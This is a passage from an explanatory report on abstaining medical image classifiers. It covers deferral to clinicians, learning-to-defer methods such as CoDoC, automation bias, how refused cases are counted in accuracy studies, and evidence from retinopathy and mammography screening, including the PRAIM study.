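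2. **Label a local sample, including images that the classifier answered confidently.** For a rare disease, the hospital can add past confirmed cases to measure sensitivity, but should leave them out when it estimates prevalence. Gross failures take few images to find. If the edema threshold had kept its 42% sensitivity at Stanford, the chance of it catching one or none of 20 patients would have been about 1 in 4,000. Certifying a low error rate takes hundreds of images, as the earlier calculations showed.

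3. **Test the shifts that the hospital expects.** A new scanner may be due next year, with no images from it yet. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, use a generative model to produce versions of an image as another scanner might have taken it, keeping the patient's anatomy largely the same. They warn that the usual tests, such as changing the brightness, can make a classifier look more robust than it is. Synthetic images are a supplement to the local sample and no replacement for it.

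4. **Monitor the rejection rate.** If a department sends 500 images a week and expects to refuse 15%, chance alone will nearly always keep the weekly rate between 10% and 20%. A rate outside that range calls for an investigation. A steady rate can still hide errors, so somebody must also keep reading a random sample of the answered images.

5. **Count refusals and errors separately by group.** Refusals need no diagnosis, so about 300 patients in each group would reveal a difference such as 15% against 25%. Errors take far longer. Kelly and colleagues estimate that testing whether sensitivity in one group matches a human reader's to within five points takes 150 to 200 cancers found at screening, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. Their two months at two services produced 73 cancers in all groups together. Hospitals will have to pool their results to answer this question.

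6. **Write the rule for resetting the threshold before the first patient.** It should name the trigger, the images to use, the person who decides and the results that would stop the system altogether. After a reset, the hospital needs to measure again on new patients, as the second mammography service shows.

The hospital should also use the local sample to decide whether to reset the threshold. If the classifier still ranks patients and its own errors about as well as it did at the original hospital, a new threshold will probably be enough, with a prevalence correction where the conditions allow it. If the ranking has collapsed, as in the endoscopy study, no threshold will fix it, and the classifier needs retraining on local images or should not be used there. Resetting the threshold on unlabelled images to restore the old rejection rate is the worst option, because it brings back the old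 workload and hides the errors.

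## Passing refused cases to a clinician

When a classifier refuses an image, a clinician has to read it, and clinicians also make mistakes. Selective error doesn't count those mistakes, so a screening programme needs sensitivity, specificity and workload measured over all patients, including those whose images the classifier refused. A classifier with excellent selective accuracy can still leave the programme finding fewer patients with the disease than its readers would have found alone.

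### A tuberculosis tally

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programme X-rays 10,000 people, 200 of whom have tuberculosis. The classifier classifies 8,000 of the X-rays, 98.45% of them correctly. The other 2,000 go to a clinician with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%.

| | People with tuberculosis | Found | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 answered by the classifier | 60 | 36 | 24 | 100 |
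| 2,000 deferred to the reader | 140 | 119 | 21 | 93 |
| Whole pathway | 200 | 155 | 45 | 193 |
| Reader alone on all 10,000 | 200 | 170 | 30 | 490 |

The pathway finds 155 of the 200 patients, while the reader alone would have found 170. The 98.45% accuracy looked good because only 60 of the 8,000 people had tuberculosis, so calling everyone normal would have been 99.25% accurate.

Even a reader who never missed a deferred case would bring the total only to 176, because the 24 patients the classifier missed never reach a reader. For the pathway to match the reader working alone, the classifier would have to find 51 of its 60 cases, or 85%, which is the reader's own sensitivity. In general, if the reader is equally good on all images, the pathway misses more patients than the reader would alone whenever the classifier's sensitivity on the images it answers is below the reader's.

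The pathway raises 297 fewer false alarms than the reader alone and saves 8,000 readings, but it misses 15 more patients, so it avoids about 20 false alarms per extra miss. If a miss counts as 20 and a false alarm as 1, as in the earlier threshold example, the totals are 1,093 for the pathway and 1,090 for the reader alone, not counting staff time. A programme that considers a missed infectious patient much worse than 20 unnecessary sputum tests should keep using the reader alone, unless staff could use the saved hours to find more patients elsewhere.

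### The cost rule with a fallible reader

Chow's rule, in that earlier example, charged 0.5 for a rejection and assumed that the clinician then made no mistakes. Now let 0.5 cover only the reading and the delay, and add the expected cost of this reader's errors. If q is the probability of disease, deferring costs

0.5 + 20 × 0.15 × q + 1 × 0.05 × (1 − q) = 0.55 + 2.95q

*Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the cost of deferral as the clinician's error multiplied by a weight, plus a fixed penalty for the consultation.

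Answering "normal" has an expected loss of 20q, which is lower than that of deferring when q is below 0.032. Answering "abnormal" has an expected loss of 1 − q, which is lower than that of deferring when q is above 0.114. The classifier therefore defers when q is between about 0.032 and 0.114, instead of between 0.025 and 0.5.

| Probability of disease | Cost of "normal" | Cost of "abnormal" | Deferring to a perfect reader | Deferring to this reader | Cheapest with this reader |
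|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.64 | "normal" |
| 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.85 | defer |
| 0.20 | 4.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.14 | "abnormal" |

Most of the change is at the upper end. A patient with a 20% chance of tuberculosis is probably healthy, but the reader would miss 15% of those who are sick, and an unnecessary sputum test is much less serious than a missed case. Even if reading cost nothing, the classifier should still answer "abnormal" when the probability of tuberculosis is above 0.24.

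This calculation assumes that the reader's error rates don't depend on the classifier's score. They often do, because an image that is hard for a network to classify may be hard for a person too. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested this by asking people whether wildlife photographs that a model would have deferred contained an animal. Without seeing the model's prediction, people were right on 66.3% of the images the model had classified correctly. On those it had got wrong, they were right 50.5% of the time, which is no better than guessing. If the tuberculosis reader's sensitivity fell to 70% on deferred X-rays, the band would narrow again, to 0.039–0.065.

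Clinicians may also do better than assumed on the images that leave the classifier unsure, because they may have last year's X-ray or know that the patient has had tuberculosis before.

### Learning to defer

Rejection by confidence depends only on how likely the classifier is to be right. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed learning to defer, which also considers how likely the clinician is to be right. They give the example of melanomas without pigment. A classifier may be poor at recognizing them, but if the clinician is even worse, the classifier should answer despite its low confidence. It should defer more readily on a disease that the clinician knows well.

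Madras and colleagues use a training loss that counts the classifier's error on each image it answers, and the reader's error plus a fixed amount on each image it defers. They prove that if the reader's loss is the same on every image, this is equivalent to ordinary rejection with a constant penalty. Learning to defer can therefore improve on a confidence threshold only if the reader is better on some images than on others.

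Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best rule for the case where every error costs the same: defer when the reader's chance of being right on this image is at least as high as the highest class probability. To learn it, they add one output to the network, for "defer", beside the outputs for the classes. Each training image needs the true label and the decision that a reader made on it. The loss for one image is

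L = −log(p of the true class) − [reader was right] × log(p of "defer")

The bracket is 1 if the reader was right and 0 otherwise. Every image pushes the network towards the true class, and images that the reader got right also push it towards deferring.

Let R be the reader's chance of being right on an image. With enough data, the output for each class approaches its true probability divided by 1 + R, and the "defer" output approaches R / (1 + R). If an image has an 80% chance of showing disease and the reader is right on 90% of such images, the outputs are 0.42 for disease, 0.11 for no disease and 0.47 for "defer", so the image goes to the reader. If the reader is right on only 70%, the outputs are 0.47, 0.12 and 0.41, so the classifier answers. A threshold on the classifier's confidence would give the same decision for both readers.

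Training the classifier and the deferral rule together also lets the classifier specialize. Mozannar and Sontag describe two groups of patients that no single straight-line boundary can classify correctly, and a reader who is always right on the larger group. A classifier trained alone to fit both groups fits neither. Joint training lets it fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the reader. In 200 simulations of this kind, joint training was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than training separate models of the disease and the reader and comparing their confidence.

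They also tested the method on chest X-rays from CheXpert, with a simulated reader. In one version, the reader was always right on X-rays showing a tube or another support device, since the reader might know the patient's history, and right on 70% of the others. For each of five findings, joint training raised the combined system's best AUC by about 0.02 to 0.04 over separate training. When the reader was instead right on 70% of all X-rays, the separately trained model of the reader gave no advantage over the classifier's confidence alone, as the theory predicts. The confidence-only method also never deferred "absent" answers, even when they were misses, because the classifier was so confident in them.

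Collecting a reader's decision on every training image is expensive. In a test on everyday photographs, Mozannar and Sontag had people's answers for only 5,000 images, so they trained a model to predict where people err and used it to fill in the missing answers. The combined system was right on 96.3% of images, compared with 95.1% for separate training, but it deferred 48% of images to people, compared with about 21%. A hospital comparing such methods should hold the number of deferred images fixed, because part of the gain may come from people reading more images.

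### CoDoC

Many hospitals buy software whose weights they can't change, which rules out joint training. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues introduced CoDoC for this situation in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2022), whose final version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. For each past case, CoDoC needs the software's score, the clinician's opinion, and the true diagnosis from a biopsy or laboratory test, but not the images. It typically needs a few hundred cases, according to Dvijotham and Cemgil in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (2023).

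CoDoC compares the software with the clinician at each score. Above the software's cut-off, its answer is always "disease", which is right for every sick patient and wrong for every healthy one. Deferring there can help only when the clinician clears a healthy patient, and can hurt only when the clinician misses a sick one. Below the cut-off, the software's answer is always "no disease", and the gains and losses swap places. The advantage of deferring at score z is therefore

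above the cut-off: (1 − λ) · f(z, cleared | healthy) − λ · f(z, missed | sick)

below the cut-off: λ · f(z, found | sick) − (1 − λ) · f(z, flagged | healthy)

Here f(z, cleared | healthy) is the share of healthy patients who have score z and whom the clinician clears, and the other three terms are defined the same way. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much sensitivity counts relative to specificity. CoDoC defers to the clinician at scores where the advantage is positive.

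Suppose that 3% of healthy patients and 10% of sick patients score just above the cut-off, and that the clinician clears 90% of those healthy patients and misses 20% of those sick ones. Deferring this group raises specificity by 2.7 points and lowers sensitivity by 2 points. CoDoC defers the group when λ is 0.5 but keeps the software's answer when λ is 0.7. CoDoC does not assume that the clinician is equally good at every score, which is the weak assumption in the cost rule.

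Small samples make the four f curves jagged, and many thresholds can then look equally good. CoDoC smooths the curves before comparing them. Smoothing made almost no difference on large datasets, but it beat a plain search for thresholds on an American mammography dataset with only 26 cancers to learn from.

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a cancer confirmed by biopsy within 39 months. In Britain two people read each mammogram, with arbitration if needed. The table gives sensitivity, then specificity, in percent. In the tuberculosis rows, the software and radiologists used chest X-rays from three screening centres in Dhaka to select people for a sputum test.

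| Setting | Clinicians alone | Software alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammograms, deferring to two readers | 67.6 / 96.1 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 68.3 / 96.9 |
| UK mammograms, deferring to one reader | 62.7 / 92.8 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 64.4 / 96.5 |
| US mammograms, another developer's software | 96.7 / 84.5 | 86.7 / 70.0 | 96.7 / 90.9 |
| Tuberculosis, product 1 | 89.4 / 62.4 | 90.9 / 65.6 | 90.5 / 68.3 |
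| Tuberculosis, product 2 | 89.4 / 62.4 | 89.5 / 62.5 | 89.3 / 64.2 |
| Tuberculosis, product 3 | 89.4 / 62.4 | 89.7 / 62.7 | 89.2 / 67.7 |
| Tuberculosis, product 4 | 89.4 / 62.4 | 91.9 / 67.9 | 90.6 / 70.8 |
| Tuberculosis, product 5 | 89.4 / 62.4 | 92.8 / 69.1 | 91.8 / 71.7 |

Dvijotham and colleagues' main reported result is that deferring to the usual two readers gave 25% fewer false positives than double reading, with no loss of detected cancers, and reduced clinicians' work by 66% (0.7 readings per woman instead of 2.1). The specificities in the table imply a smaller drop in false positives, about a fifth.

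They also suggest replacing double reading with CoDoC and a single reader, who would read only 15% of the mammograms. They call this more accurate than double reading because specificity is higher and their test did not count a drop in sensitivity of up to five points as a loss. Sensitivity is 3.2 points lower, so this arrangement would miss about 13 more of the 414 cancers. As with tuberculosis, there is far less reading and there are fewer false alarms, but more patients are missed.

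For tuberculosis, CoDoC improved three of the five products, cutting their false positives by 5–15% with a radiologist reading roughly one X-ray in three or four. With products 4 and 5, specificity also rose, but sensitivity fell by a point or more, and the team did not count the result as an improvement. To check whether any other rule could have done better, they let the system defer in up to ten separate score ranges and chose the ranges on the test data itself, which gives an unfairly good result. Even so, it hardly beat either product alone, so no deferral rule based on the score could have helped significantly. A rule that also used the image might still find X-rays on which the radiologists do better. A hospital can run the same check on its own past cases before it pays for a deferral system.

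CoDoC also improved on every individual reader in the British test, including readers whose decisions it had not learned from. But all of these results are retrospective simulations, unlike the randomized mammography trials of other software. When CoDoC deferred a case, the team used the decision a clinician had made years earlier. That clinician had read the case in an ordinary list and did not know that software had declined to answer.

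### Tests since CoDoC

*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes later theoretical work that extends the training losses to several readers, populations of readers and numerical predictions. Most experiments still use simulated readers.

Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) tested learning to defer with real radiologists' readings in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*. They describe their study as the first to do this on medical images, although CoDoC had already used radiologists' recorded decisions. Their dataset, Collab-CXR, has 324 chest X-rays that radiologists read both with and without AI help. Because different radiologists read different images, the team pooled the radiologists into one average reader for each condition.

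The software alone was right on 92.0% of findings, the pooled radiologists on 91.9%, and the radiologists with AI help on 92.3%. Standard learning to defer, which chose between the software and the unaided radiologists, reached 92.0%, the same as the software alone. When the system could also defer and show the radiologists the software's output, accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38% of cases deferred.

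That jump deserves caution because one version of the system reached 97.4% when it received only the name of the finding, not the image or the software's score. Such a rule can only pick one option per finding and use it for every patient. For this to gain five points, the relative performance of the three options would have to vary greatly between findings, even though their averages are almost equal. The team also found a gain on two larger datasets, but there they simulated both the software and the AI-assisted radiologists.

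### A reader who sees only the hard cases

Deferral changes the mix of X-rays that radiologists read. In the tuberculosis tally, 2% of all the X-rays show the disease, but 7% of the deferred ones do, and the deferred set leaves out the easy normal films. Radiologists learn when to call an X-ray abnormal on an ordinary mix of patients. Nobody can tell from their past readings whether the new mix would make them more suspicious or more tired.

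Deferral also saves less time than the number of images suggests. When planning their wildlife system, Bondi and colleagues allowed 5 to 10 seconds for a difficult image and 1 second for an easy one. If deferred X-rays took five times as long to read as the others, the 2,000 in the tally would take 56% of the time needed for all 10,000, so the reader would save 44% of the time instead of 80%.

### What the reader is told

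Bondi and colleagues recruited 198 people online and gave each of them 80 deferred photographs. The message beside each photograph included the fact that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, both, or neither. The two figures in the right-hand column are calculated from the averages in their paper.

| Accuracy | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% | about 56% |
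| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% | about 59% |

Telling people that the model had deferred an image improved their accuracy, perhaps because they looked harder at an image they expected to be difficult. Showing them the model's prediction reduced their accuracy. On images the model had got wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, less often than if they had guessed at random. The researchers had chosen the photographs so that the model was right on exactly half, which made its predictions no better than chance. But a model's predictions are least reliable on the images it defers, so it makes sense to hide them.

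In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 259 hospital clinicians. Each clinician treated nine patients on paper, drawn from 45 real cases of acute respiratory failure caused by pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive lung disease or a combination of them. The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, half the clinicians saw the software's score for every disease. The other half saw the same scores, but with every wrong prediction and a few right ones replaced by the message "the model defers to you". These clinicians first had to confirm they understood that the message meant no prediction either way.

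The table covers only the decisions for which the software's prediction was wrong or withheld.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatment not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the wrong predictions removed the extra overtreatment but none of the extra undertreatment. The clinicians seem to have taken a missing prediction for a disease as a sign that the patient didn't have it. Jabbour and colleagues suggest another possible reason, that the diseases with a visible score came to mind more easily. Clinicians also rated these cases slightly harder, at 1.27 on a four-point scale compared with 1.17 without AI.

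Undertreatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such software and by 2 points among those who had, so experience may help. The experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to separate the effects of experience, age and profession. Every clinician did the unaided cases first, and no comparison group continued without AI, so tiredness may explain part of the rise in both groups.

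These results do not necessarily contradict those of Bondi and colleagues, whose participants faced one yes-or-no question and saw either the full prediction or none. The clinicians saw scores for some diseases and no scores for others. Radiologists would be in the clinicians' position if they used the design suggested earlier for images with several findings, in which a chest X-ray system reports its confident findings and marks the rest "not assessed". They should probably be told explicitly that an unassessed disease may be present. If the tuberculosis reader's miss rate also rose by 11 percentage points, the reader would find 104 of the 140 deferred cases, and the whole pathway would find 140 of 200.

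AI output can also change how sure readers feel, which matters if their own doubt is the last safeguard. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists changed their confidence in 19.2% of mammogram readings after seeing the AI's output, usually upwards, but changed their assessment in only 9.7%. The study had no group that reread the images without AI, so a second look may explain some of these changes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection* reports that AI support raised dentists' confidence in both right and wrong answers. Specialist radiologists still felt clearly surer when they were right than when they were wrong, but this difference shrank for students and general dentists. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, describe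 how a low AI score could lead a radiologist to drop a well-founded suspicion.

One way to limit this is for the reader to decide before seeing the software's output. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* (Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of this with four junior radiologists in Iran. One version reversed the usual deferral, with the software deciding whenever the radiologist was unsure. Another took the more serious of the two opinions and raised the AUC from 83.0% to 88.4%. The study excluded mammograms that experts had called "probably benign", a category for findings that need an early follow-up, so the cases that puzzled the junior readers were mostly clear to experts. The software may do less well on images that are ambiguous to everyone. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a meeting report, summarizes a study of 227 radiologists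 in which errors fell by 10 percentage points when the reader was unsure and the AI was confident. This approach offers little for images that are difficult for both the reader and the software, which make up much of a deferred list.

A hospital can test how its planned message about deferred cases affects readers before using it in patient care. Half the readers see past images that the classifier would have deferred, mixed unmarked into their ordinary lists, and the other half see the same images in a separate list with the message. To detect a rise in missed cases from 15% to 26%, each group would need about 200 readings of images with the disease, and more if only a few readers take part.

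## Testing an abstaining system in the clinic

Researchers testing an abstaining classifier in the clinic have to decide how to count the patients who got no answer, and that choice can change the reported sensitivity by more than ten percentage points. They also have to find out what happened to the patients the software cleared, which can take years. Most of the clinical evidence comes from breast screening, where studies range from simulations on stored mammograms to a randomized trial of more than 100,000 women.

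### Patients without a result

Suppose that a classifier examines 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease, and gives no result for 12 of the sick patients and 60 of the healthy ones. An ordinary accuracy study uses a two-by-two table, with positive and negative results against sick and healthy patients. An abstaining classifier needs a three-by-two table:

| | Sick | Healthy | All |
|---|---|---|---|
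| Positive | 79 | 84 | 163 |
| No result | 12 | 60 | 72 |
| Negative | 9 | 756 | 765 |
| All | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Researchers have four common ways of turning this table into sensitivity and specificity:

| How the study counts "no result" | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves those patients out | 79 of 88 (89.8%) | 756 of 840 (90.0%) |
| As positive | 91 of 100 (91.0%) | 756 of 900 (84.0%) |
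| As negative | 79 of 100 (79.0%) | 816 of 900 (90.7%) |
| As an error | 79 of 100 (79.0%) | 756 of 900 (84.0%) |

The right way to count refused images depends on what the clinic does with those patients. Counting them as positive suits a clinic that sends all of them for further tests, and counting them as negative suits one that sends them home. If a clinician reads the 72 refused images, the study needs to include the clinician's answers too. If that clinician had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%, as in the tuberculosis tally, the whole pathway would have a sensitivity of about 89% and a specificity of about 90%.

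The last row of the table, "intention to diagnose", counts every missing result as a failure of the test. *A 3-by-2 Table with an Intention-to-Diagnose Approach* (Schuetz, Schlattmann and Dewey, 2012) applied this method to 26 studies of CT scans of the coronary arteries, with 2,298 patients. Some of these scans are unreadable, often because of calcium in the vessel walls. Pooled sensitivity was 98.2% when the unreadable scans were left out and 92.7% when they were counted as errors.

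Ma, Suri and Chu (2014), in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, objected that intention to diagnose is too harsh. In one of their simulations, the test had a true sensitivity of 70% and specificity of 90%, and 10% of results were missing. Leaving out the missing results gave almost exactly the right sensitivity and specificity, while intention to diagnose understated both by about 12% of their true values.

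Their argument assumes that, among the sick patients, whether a result is missing is unrelated to what it would have been. That is reasonable for a urine sample contaminated by accident. An abstaining classifier breaks the assumption by design, because it refuses the images it would probably get wrong. If the classifier in the example had been forced to answer and had found half of the 12 refused sick patients, its sensitivity would have been 85%, compared with 89.8% among the patients it answered. The 89.8% is correct for those patients but is a poor measure of the test as a whole. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023) describes intention to diagnose as a way to find the lower bounds.

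The reason for a missing result also matters. *Diagnostic accuracy studies* (Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues, 2013) separates invalid results from valid but inconclusive ones. A blurred photograph gives an invalid result, and a second photograph may solve the problem. A sharp image that gets a confidence of 0.55 gives a valid but inconclusive result, and repeating the test will probably give another low score. A study should therefore report the two kinds separately, each split by whether the patient had the disease.

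Shinkins and colleagues use CT scans for bladder cancer to show how leaving out inconclusive results can make a test look more accurate. When the 15% of scans that were inconclusive were excluded, sensitivity was 94%, specificity was 100%, and 99% of positive results were correct. In practice, doctors would have sent patients with inconclusive scans for the same invasive examination as those with positive scans. When inconclusive scans were counted as positive, specificity was 83%, and only 58% of the patients sent for the examination had cancer.

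### What regulators and reporting guidelines ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, advises against dropping unclear results. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) warns that discarding them will probably bias the estimates. One option it offers is to report sensitivity and specificity twice, counting the unclear results first as positive and then as negative. In the example, sensitivity and specificity would be 91.0% and 84.0% with the unclear results counted as positive, and 79.0% and 90.7% with them counted as negative. The FDA also recommends giving the number of unclear results among patients with and without the disease, and accounting for everyone the study planned to test, did test and left out of the analysis.

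Journals rely on STARD, a checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy that includes an item on how authors handled indeterminate results. EQUATOR Network's *Indeterminate results* gives the example of an appendicitis study that counted every indeterminate result as an error. STARD-AI, published in 2025, adapts the checklist to AI. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, it keeps the core of STARD and adds items on where the images came from, who labelled them, how the developers built the algorithm, and how the algorithm performed on outside data and across groups of patients.

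Reporting checklists only help if authors follow them, and many don't. Shinkins and colleagues collected reviews covering 1,156 accuracy studies and found that only 35% had reported unclear or missing results in the way STARD asks. STARD-AI is longer than STARD, and *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* lists its length as a possible barrier to its use.

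Studies of abstaining classifiers need to explain the threshold as fully as the refusals. Shinkins and colleagues ask authors to state how and when they chose the cut-offs that define an inconclusive range, which would show whether they chose them using the test patients.

### Ungradable photographs in diabetic eye screening

Screening for diabetic retinopathy was the first field in which software gave a diagnosis without a doctor reading the image. In 2018, the FDA authorized IDx-DR, which analyzes retinal photographs taken in a primary care clinic and reports either that the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye doctor, or that the patient should be tested again in a year. It gives no result when the photographs are too poor to grade, but low confidence in the diagnosis does not trigger a refusal.

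Michael Abràmoff and colleagues published the trial behind that decision in 2018. The software found 173 of 198 patients with more than mild disease (87.4%) and cleared 556 of 621 without it (89.5%). These 819 patients were 96.1% of those who could have received a result, which implies that about 33 did not get one.

If those 33 patients had the disease as often as the others, eight of them would have been sick. Counting all 33 as errors gives a sensitivity of 84.0%, and counting them all as positive gives 87.9%. Specificity is 86.1% either way. The trial had set 85% as the sensitivity to beat, so even with so few missing results, the method of counting could put the estimate on either side of the target. Counting them as positive better matches a clinic that refers every patient with ungradable photographs to an eye doctor. The number of sick patients among the 33 is the important unknown,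 and it may be higher than eight, because cataracts and small pupils spoil photographs and may well be more common in people with advanced diabetes.

Refusals can be much more common outside a trial. In 2020, Emma Beede and colleagues at Google reported that a different retinopathy system rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images in Thai clinics. Nurses often took the photographs in rooms that were too bright, and patients with rejected images had to travel to a specialist. If one patient in five gets no result, a fifth of healthy patients are sent for an examination they don't need, even if the software never makes a mistake. This problem doesn't show up in a trial with trained photographers and a 96% success rate, so a clinic should measure its own rate of ungradable photographs before it relies on the published specificity.

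### Simulations on stored mammograms

Many European programmes, like Britain's, use double reading. Only a few women in every thousand have cancer, so nearly all of this work goes into reading normal images.

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a classifier with two thresholds on German mammograms. The software labelled an exam normal if its score fell below the lower threshold and suspicious if it rose above the upper one, and left the rest to the radiologist. The team set both thresholds on validation images, then tested the system on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal exams from two other screening sites.

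| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Software answering every exam | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Software answering only when confident | 89.8% | 94.4% |

The software did worse than a radiologist when it had to classify every exam, but the two together did better than either alone. This was because the software could decline to answer, and on the exams it did answer, it ranked cancers above normal exams better than radiologists did. The software correctly cleared 63% of the exams.

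The simulation by Leibig and colleagues makes two generous assumptions. It assumes that the radiologist accepts every warning from the software, and it includes only cancers that the original screening found. If both radiologists missed a cancer in the original reading, the simulation therefore does not count it against the software for clearing it or in the software's favor for finding it. Vara, which makes the software, paid for the study and employed several of its authors.

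A Dutch study went further in testing how to decide when the software should answer. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes how Sarah Verboom and colleagues used 41,469 exams from 15,522 women in Utrecht. They divided the women into two halves, chose the uncertainty measure and its threshold on one half, and tested them on the other. In the simulation, the software decided alone whether to recall a woman when it was certain, and two radiologists read the remaining exams.

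The best measure was the entropy of the average cancer probability for the most suspicious region. With a single probability per exam, using this measure means deferring exams whose scores fall in a middle band. The software answered 38% of exams, which left radiologists with 61.9% of their usual reading. Detection was 6.6 cancers per 1,000 exams, compared with 6.7 for two radiologists, and the recall rate was 23.6 per 1,000, compared with 23.9. The software's AUC was 0.96 on the exams it was certain about and 0.87 on the others.

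The software confidently cleared one cancer that the radiologists had found. It was a ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), an early cancer still confined to the milk ducts, and the two original readers had disagreed about it. The software was more often uncertain about younger women with dense breasts, so they would still have had two human readers while others had none. It would have made about 19% of the recall decisions without a radiologist. Verboom suggested that radiologists might check those recalls, since most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram.

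Like the tests of CoDoC, both studies reuse decisions that radiologists made years earlier. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviews 13 such studies, 11 of which simulated the workflow on past cases or compared periods before and after the software was introduced.

Some simulations in that review isolate the effect of abstention by having the software clear exams without otherwise helping the radiologists. In a Swedish simulation, the software cleared the lowest-scoring exams and two radiologists read the rest, and detection fell from 8.60 to 8.19 cancers per 1,000. In an American simulation, it fell from 6.52 to 6.48. Detection could not have risen, because the simulations kept the radiologists' original decisions and the software could only remove cancers they had detected.

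### PRAIM

The largest study of such a system in use is PRAIM, which followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The study used a later version of the software whose use Leibig and colleagues had simulated.

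The software tagged the least suspicious exams as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist and had a "safety net" for the most suspicious ones. If a radiologist judged one of those exams normal, the software showed an alert with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist could change the decision or dismiss the alert. Exams in between had neither a tag nor an alert. The tag was only advice, so radiologists could still read the 56.7% of exams that carried it.

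In the AI group, at least one of the two radiologists had reported the exam in the AI software. After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in this group and 5.7 in the group without AI, so the software was associated with a 17.6% higher rate (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without.

The groups were not randomized. Radiologists chose for each exam whether to use the AI software, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the tagged exams in the AI software and then switched to their usual program for harder exams, partly because it had better tools for comparing views. As a result, 59.4% of exams in the AI group had the tag, compared with 53.3% in the other group, which therefore had more cancers to find. Without adjustment, this difference would have made the software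 look worse than it was.

The team learned of this habit during the study and had to replace its planned analysis. It compared several statistical corrections in simulations and picked the only one that was both unbiased and sensitive enough. This method gives most weight to exams that were about equally likely to end up in either group, based on which radiologists read them and whether they had the tag. A check with a made-up treatment gave a difference of 0.8%, close to the expected zero. That is reassuring, but the adjustment uses only the tag and the pair of readers, so it would miss cases where radiologists switched programs because of something they saw in the image.

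The tagged exams give the closest view of what abstention would mean in practice:

| | AI group | Group without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Exams tagged "normal" | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Recalled anyway | 1,905 | 1,162 |
| Cancers found among them | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers per 10,000 tagged exams | 1.3 | 2.3 |

If radiologists had not read the tagged exams in the AI group, they would have missed those 20 cancers and avoided nearly 1,900 false alarms. Two readers per exam comes to about 15,500 readings per cancer found, or roughly 170 hours at the average of 39 seconds that radiologists spent on a tagged exam.

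Radiologists who could see the tag found cancers in tagged exams only about half as often as those who could not. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty. The tag may have made them less careful, since they spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged exams and 30 seconds on exams with no label. Or radiologists who spotted something on a tagged exam may have switched to the usual program to mark it, which could have moved the exam into the other group. Either way, the 20 cancers are probably fewer than careful readers would have found.

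The safety net had a much larger effect. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077 of them (48%), whereas the simulation had assumed they would accept all of them. The accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the second reader may have flagged some of them independently.

The team also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged exams. Radiologists would have had 56.7% less reading, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% above that of the group without AI, and the recall rate would have been 15% lower. But this comparison combines the extra cancers found through the alerts with the cancers missed in unread exams, so the total can look good even if the clearing threshold is badly chosen. A hospital could keep the alerts and still have radiologists read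 every exam.

Detecting more cancers is not necessarily a benefit. Of the one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women, about 0.6 was DCIS, some of which would never have caused harm. The detection rate for invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, but chance could explain the difference.

### AITIC and GEMINI

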